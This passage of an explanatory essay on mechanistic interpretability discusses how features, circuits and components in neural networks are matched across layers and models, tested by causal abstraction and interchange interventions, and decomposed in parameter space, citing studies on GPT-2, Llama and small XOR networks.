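The test searches the base model for the feature's direction in the chat model. If fine-tuning had turned the feature to a new direction, the test could wrongly label it as specific to the chat model.

One way to avoid both problems is to drop the penalty on size and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text. The remaining latents don't shrink, and a shared latent takes up one place where a split pair would take up two. Training therefore favors shared latents, although it might also merge features that are only similar.

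### Models with separate histories

Two models trained from different random starting points don't share a coordinate system. The first entry in one model's activation vector doesn't correspond to the first entry in the other's, and the vectors may have different numbers of entries. Researchers therefore can't meaningfully compare directions without first mapping one model's activations to the other's, but they can still compare how the models respond to the same text.

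The simplest method matches individual neurons by the correlation of their activity. If a neuron in one model has activations of 0, 3, 0, 5 and 1 on five texts, and a neuron in the other has 1, 7, 1, 11 and 3, their correlation is 1, because each value in the second list is twice the first plus one. Correlation is the cosine similarity of the two lists after subtracting their averages, so matching by a correlation cut-off isn't transitive either. The result also depends on which texts are used. A "coff" neuron and a coffee neuron would match well unless the texts included one about coffins.

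Other methods compare whole spaces. Lindsey and colleagues credit Laakso and Cottrell with the idea of comparing the distances between inputs in each space. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "car" in both models, the two spaces share some structure even though their coordinates differ. A related method, model stitching, uses a trained translation layer to feed one model's activations into a later layer of another, and tests how well the combination works.

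These methods can find that the spaces are similar without finding matching features. Two models can have the same distances between all points while their units differ, because the same space can be described with different axes.

The idea that models converge on the same features is still a hypothesis. In its favour, Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar curve detectors in different vision models and similar attention heads in different language models. They also trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes and looked for groups of layers that tended to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers formed another, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new representations in their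 middle layers. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports that some concepts emerge only above a certain model size.

Models of about the same size can also differ in how their features develop during training. He et al. found that almost all the features in Pythia-6.9B's scoring vectors persisted through training, whereas most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. The two models differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. The proportions also changed with the dictionary's settings.

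A low match rate between two models' SAEs is weak evidence against convergence. If only 30% of latents match between two SAEs trained on the same model, then a 30% match between SAEs from different models, using the same matching rule, might mean that the models are as alike as the method can detect. Studies of convergence therefore need to report both rates.

### If each step matches but the ends do not

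A latent in layer 10 can have a good match in layer 11, which has a good match in layer 12, and so on to layer 20, even though the first and last latents have little in common. When Balagansky and colleagues chained their matches from layer to layer, the results were adequate for nearby layers but differed more from those of direct matching as the layers got farther apart. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) also found that existing methods were less accurate for distant layers.

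If similarity is the criterion, the latents in layers 10 and 20 are different features. But then, as with the gradually changing bicycle, the feature must have ended somewhere in between, even though no single step looks like an ending.

Another answer is causal continuity, the idea that something persists if each stage of it produces the next. An old woman may have little in common with the girl she once was, but there is an unbroken causal path between them. The deactivation experiments provide this kind of evidence for features. Causal history might also explain a surprising result from earlier work, in which strengthening a latent for London in layer 12 made a model write about fashion. Laptev and colleagues traced the latent back and found that its predecessors in early layers concerned fashion. (The direction in layer 12 may also simply overlap with one for fashion, which would explain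 the result without any history.)

But causal continuity isn't enough to make two features the same. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature for words that indicate uniqueness, which an MLP computes from features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". Those features help produce the uniqueness feature, but they aren't identical to it. A feature can also have two successors. If both were identical to it, they would have to be identical to each other, even if one responded to London and the other to fashion. Causal continuity also can't connect features in separately trained models, since neither feature produced the other.

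Combining the two answers works better. We could say that a feature persists if each stage produces the next without branching and the feature stays active on the same inputs throughout. A feature that changes only in direction would still count as the same feature. The particle-physics path would not count as one feature, because the texts it responds to seem to change along the way, but the latent in layer 24 could still be a descendant of the one in layer 6.

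A feature that persists in this sense may still not be usable in the same way. Suppose a company monitors a model for harmful requests by measuring its activations along one direction, then trains the model further. If the feature's direction turns by 80 degrees but the feature stays active on the same requests, it has persisted, but the old monitor will miss most of its activation.

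## Whether a component can be identified by what it does

Under a functional criterion, two model components are the same if they play the same causal role. A component's causal role consists of what activates it and how it then affects the rest of the model. Similarly, an artificial heart and a natural one both pump blood, though they are made of different materials. The criterion doesn't depend on directions, so it can be applied to two models that share no coordinates, or to a feature whose direction has changed during training.

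The criterion can only establish that two components are of the same kind. Two attention heads that do the same job are still two heads, just as a sentence can contain two occurrences of one word. The criterion could also lead to a regress, because most of a component's causes and effects are other components, which we would have to identify by their roles too. The regress can stop at the model's input and output, since model tokens have an exact criterion of identity.

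### Heads named for their behaviour

Researchers name many attention heads by what they do. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. An induction head attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace", the word after the first "Ada", and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Any head that does this is an induction head, whatever its layer or model.

An attention head's role can depend on what other heads are doing. In indirect object identification, a standard test, a model has to continue a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". GPT-2 has name-mover heads that copy the right name to the output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also describes backup heads, which are largely inactive in ordinary runs but take over if researchers disable the name movers. The two groups have different roles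 in ordinary runs, but they are much more alike if a role includes what a head would do when other heads are disabled. The criterion therefore has to specify which circumstances count.

### Finding a circuit by removing connections

To find the circuit for a task, researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry the output of one node to the input of another. Removing an edge means replacing what it carries with zero or with a value from another input. One method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. Chen and colleagues mostly study a stricter kind of circuit called a sheaf, which has to perform the task while every other edge carries zero.

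Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a sheaf that performs the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first sheaf's edges. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both got every test sentence right, but they shared only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from about 32,500 edges, would share about 46.

 

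In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared every time, whereas 20 random sets would almost certainly share none. Those 11 edges by themselves performed the task with over 90% accuracy, and just three of them reached 86.7%. When the researchers deleted the three edges from the sheaves they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. But when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found working sheaves for each group that contained none of the three edges.

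The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP and one head in layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2022, had found that this head normally lowers the scores of names. That may be how the path succeeds, since the wrong name appears twice in the sentence and the right one only once. If so, the same head works against the name movers in the full model and solves the task when nearly everything else is removed.

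Fewer circuits qualify when the task is defined more strictly. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match all of the model's next-token probabilities.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

A circuit shows which parts matter, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm, aligns each of its variables with part of the network, and tests whether changing the two has the same effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The task is to say whether two pairs of items are alike in being matched or mismatched. The algorithm has three steps:

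1. *B*₁ records whether the first pair matches.
2. *B*₂ records whether the second pair matches.
3. The answer is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

The network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

If we write *p* for $h_1 + h_2$ and *q* for $h_3 + h_4$, the remaining layers compute

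$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

and the answer is "yes" if *y* is zero. The proposal is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together correspond to *B*₁. To test it, we run the network on a base input and a source input, then repeat the base run with $h_1$ and $h_2$ taken from the source run:

| Run | Input | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
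| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with the swap | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the algorithm, the same swap changes *B*₁ from "match" to "mismatch". Both pairs now count as mismatched, so the algorithm also answers "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the two answers agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the network and the algorithm agree after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

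The IIA over the 256 pairs of inputs is 1. Aligning *B*₁ with $h_1$ alone would give 0.69, because $h_1$ misses mismatches in which the second number is larger. Swapping nothing would give 0.5.

Trained networks rarely keep variables in separate neurons, so distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps some of the new coordinates. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task seemed not to implement the algorithm when they looked only at groups of neurons, but did when they allowed a rotation. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) caution in *PLOT* that a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports an alignment on the pairs tested, but doesn't by itself establish that the network implements the algorithm.

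### Counting the explanations that pass

If these tests identified components by their roles, we would hope that only one explanation would pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

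They first listed every circuit and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched their variables. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 different alignments that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

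Some of this variety is less troubling than it looks from the totals. Adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit can produce another working circuit, so many of the 85 circuits probably overlap. The interpretations also had to use variables with only two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, the neuron looks like an OR gate, and with a cutoff between 1 and 2, it looks like an AND gate. The neuron counts the true inputs, and each label describes part of that.

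As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity accounts for some of the alternatives.

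### Every subset of twelve neurons

Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of such groups in four small pretrained models. The study was prompted by a demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

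In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz also replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. The preference hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. This suggests that the neurons don't store knowledge about capitals, even though setting them to zero makes it look as if they do.

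Zeroing and resampling these neurons give different results because they make different comparisons. Taking the fuse out of a radio silences it, but swapping in another radio's fuse doesn't change the programme. Zeroing shows that the model depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, and resampling shows that they carry little or no information specific to the question, so a description of their role needs both results.

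The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer, in this case "Simba". In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one, "Scar". Changing random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

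The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the line between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because many different small changes can reverse a nearly even choice.

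Two separate subsets that both change "Scar" to "Simba" have the same effect on the answer, but they may produce it through different later components. Whether they have the same role depends on how much of the path to the answer we count as part of that role. The activations also may not carry "Simba" specifically, because activations from unrelated two-step questions also weakened the right answer considerably. The study tested only subsets of 12 chosen neurons, so subsets that include other neurons may work too.

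### How flexible an alignment may be

The rotation in distributed alignment search is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes activations before the swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations. The input can then be recovered exactly from the activations, so a complicated enough map can do the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. It computes the algorithm's answer and produces activations that make the network give that answer.

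Sutter and colleagues could perfectly align an algorithm for the name task with language models that had random weights. They could also align it with small trained models that had never learned the task. With linear maps, the alignment was close to perfect only after a model had been trained.

Researchers have proposed several restrictions:

- Allow only rotations or other linear maps, on the assumption that features are directions.
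- Limit how far a swap can push activations away from those the model normally produces, along the directions that affect its behaviour, as in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).
- Compute each variable from its own block of coordinates, as in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026).
- Test whether the alignment predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which maps to allow are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

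The first restriction isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. The proposed variable records whether to carry a one, so changing it should turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. The map had linked two directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that shifts the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both directions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly seems to need them for addition, although other components might have compensated.

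The same method also "found" a rule that makes a verb plural when its subject is a woman, which no competent model of English should follow. Limiting swaps to normal activations may not prevent such mistakes, because the direction that changes the output can be one the model uses on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite a further condition on representations that does address the problem, namely that the system has to use the information to perform the task. A removal test is better evidence of what the model uses a direction for than a swap, which shows what changing the direction can do.

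### Units in the weights

Activations are the results of a model's computation, and the weights determine how the model carries it out. Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights by splitting them into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

In the small network above, the table of weights for the first layer can be written as

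$$W = a a^\top + b b^\top, \qquad a = (1, -1, 0, 0), \quad b = (0, 0, 1, -1)$$

The first component compares the first pair of inputs, and the second compares the second pair. When the first pair matches, the first component contributes nothing, so we can remove it without changing the answer. But the same table can also be split another way:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)(a+b)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)(a-b)^\top$$

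Each of these components mixes the two comparisons. If only one pair is mismatched, the network needs both components, whereas it needs only one from the first split. The requirement to use few components therefore favours the first split, although both splits add up to the same weights.

The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), looked for components that give the shortest description of the network's behaviour on each input. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale up. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the latest version to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

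This version splits each table of weights into subcomponents of the form $u_c v_c^\top$, which respond to one direction and write to another. A separate network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent for the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then tests altered weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

plus a small remainder that the subcomponents don't capture. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount. Training penalises changes in the model's output, both for random choices of $m_c$ and for choices selected to do as much damage as possible.

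The damaging choices matter because components can cancel each other out. If one raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A test that removes everything outside a circuit at once could miss both components. Under this method both would count as important, so it describes what the model does more strictly than such a circuit test.

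Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. It can therefore be a mistake to look for the one head responsible for a behaviour, even if some heads do what their names describe.

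The decomposition is imperfect. When unimportant subcomponents were removed or weakened, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training compute, depending on the method. A short search for damaging combinations found ones that changed the model's output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a search eight times as long found ones that changed it drastically (25.3). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable. In the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they call the method more or less ready for larger models, which seems optimistic given these results.

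### One right decomposition or several useful ones

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply to the non-uniqueness results, which is that an explanation only has to help us predict or control the model, and several explanations can do this. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

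Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is a correct explanation of a network's behaviour to find, because the network's internal computations already contain one, which they call the ur-explanation. They count any other explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so it can be wrong even if it predicts every output.

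The addition example partly supports them. The claim that Llama adds numbers by using the two linked directions correctly predicts what happens after a swap, but it seems to be false. A pragmatist can reject it too, because it wrongly predicts that removing the directions would ruin the model's arithmetic. If explanations have to predict the results of more interventions, the two views differ less about which ones to reject.

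But two sets of axes can describe the same activations exactly, so matching the activations doesn't determine how to divide them into components. Both sets would pass Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test. Bushnaq and colleagues' method aims to find a network's true mechanisms, but they note that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

Many of the competing explanations are also compatible. Two different circuits can each be enough to perform a task, and the explanations conflict only if someone calls one circuit *the* mechanism. How many circuits we need to find depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to show that a model can perform the name task with few components needs only one, but a company that wants to remove a dangerous ability has to find every circuit that could support it, including backups that stay inactive until the main components are gone.
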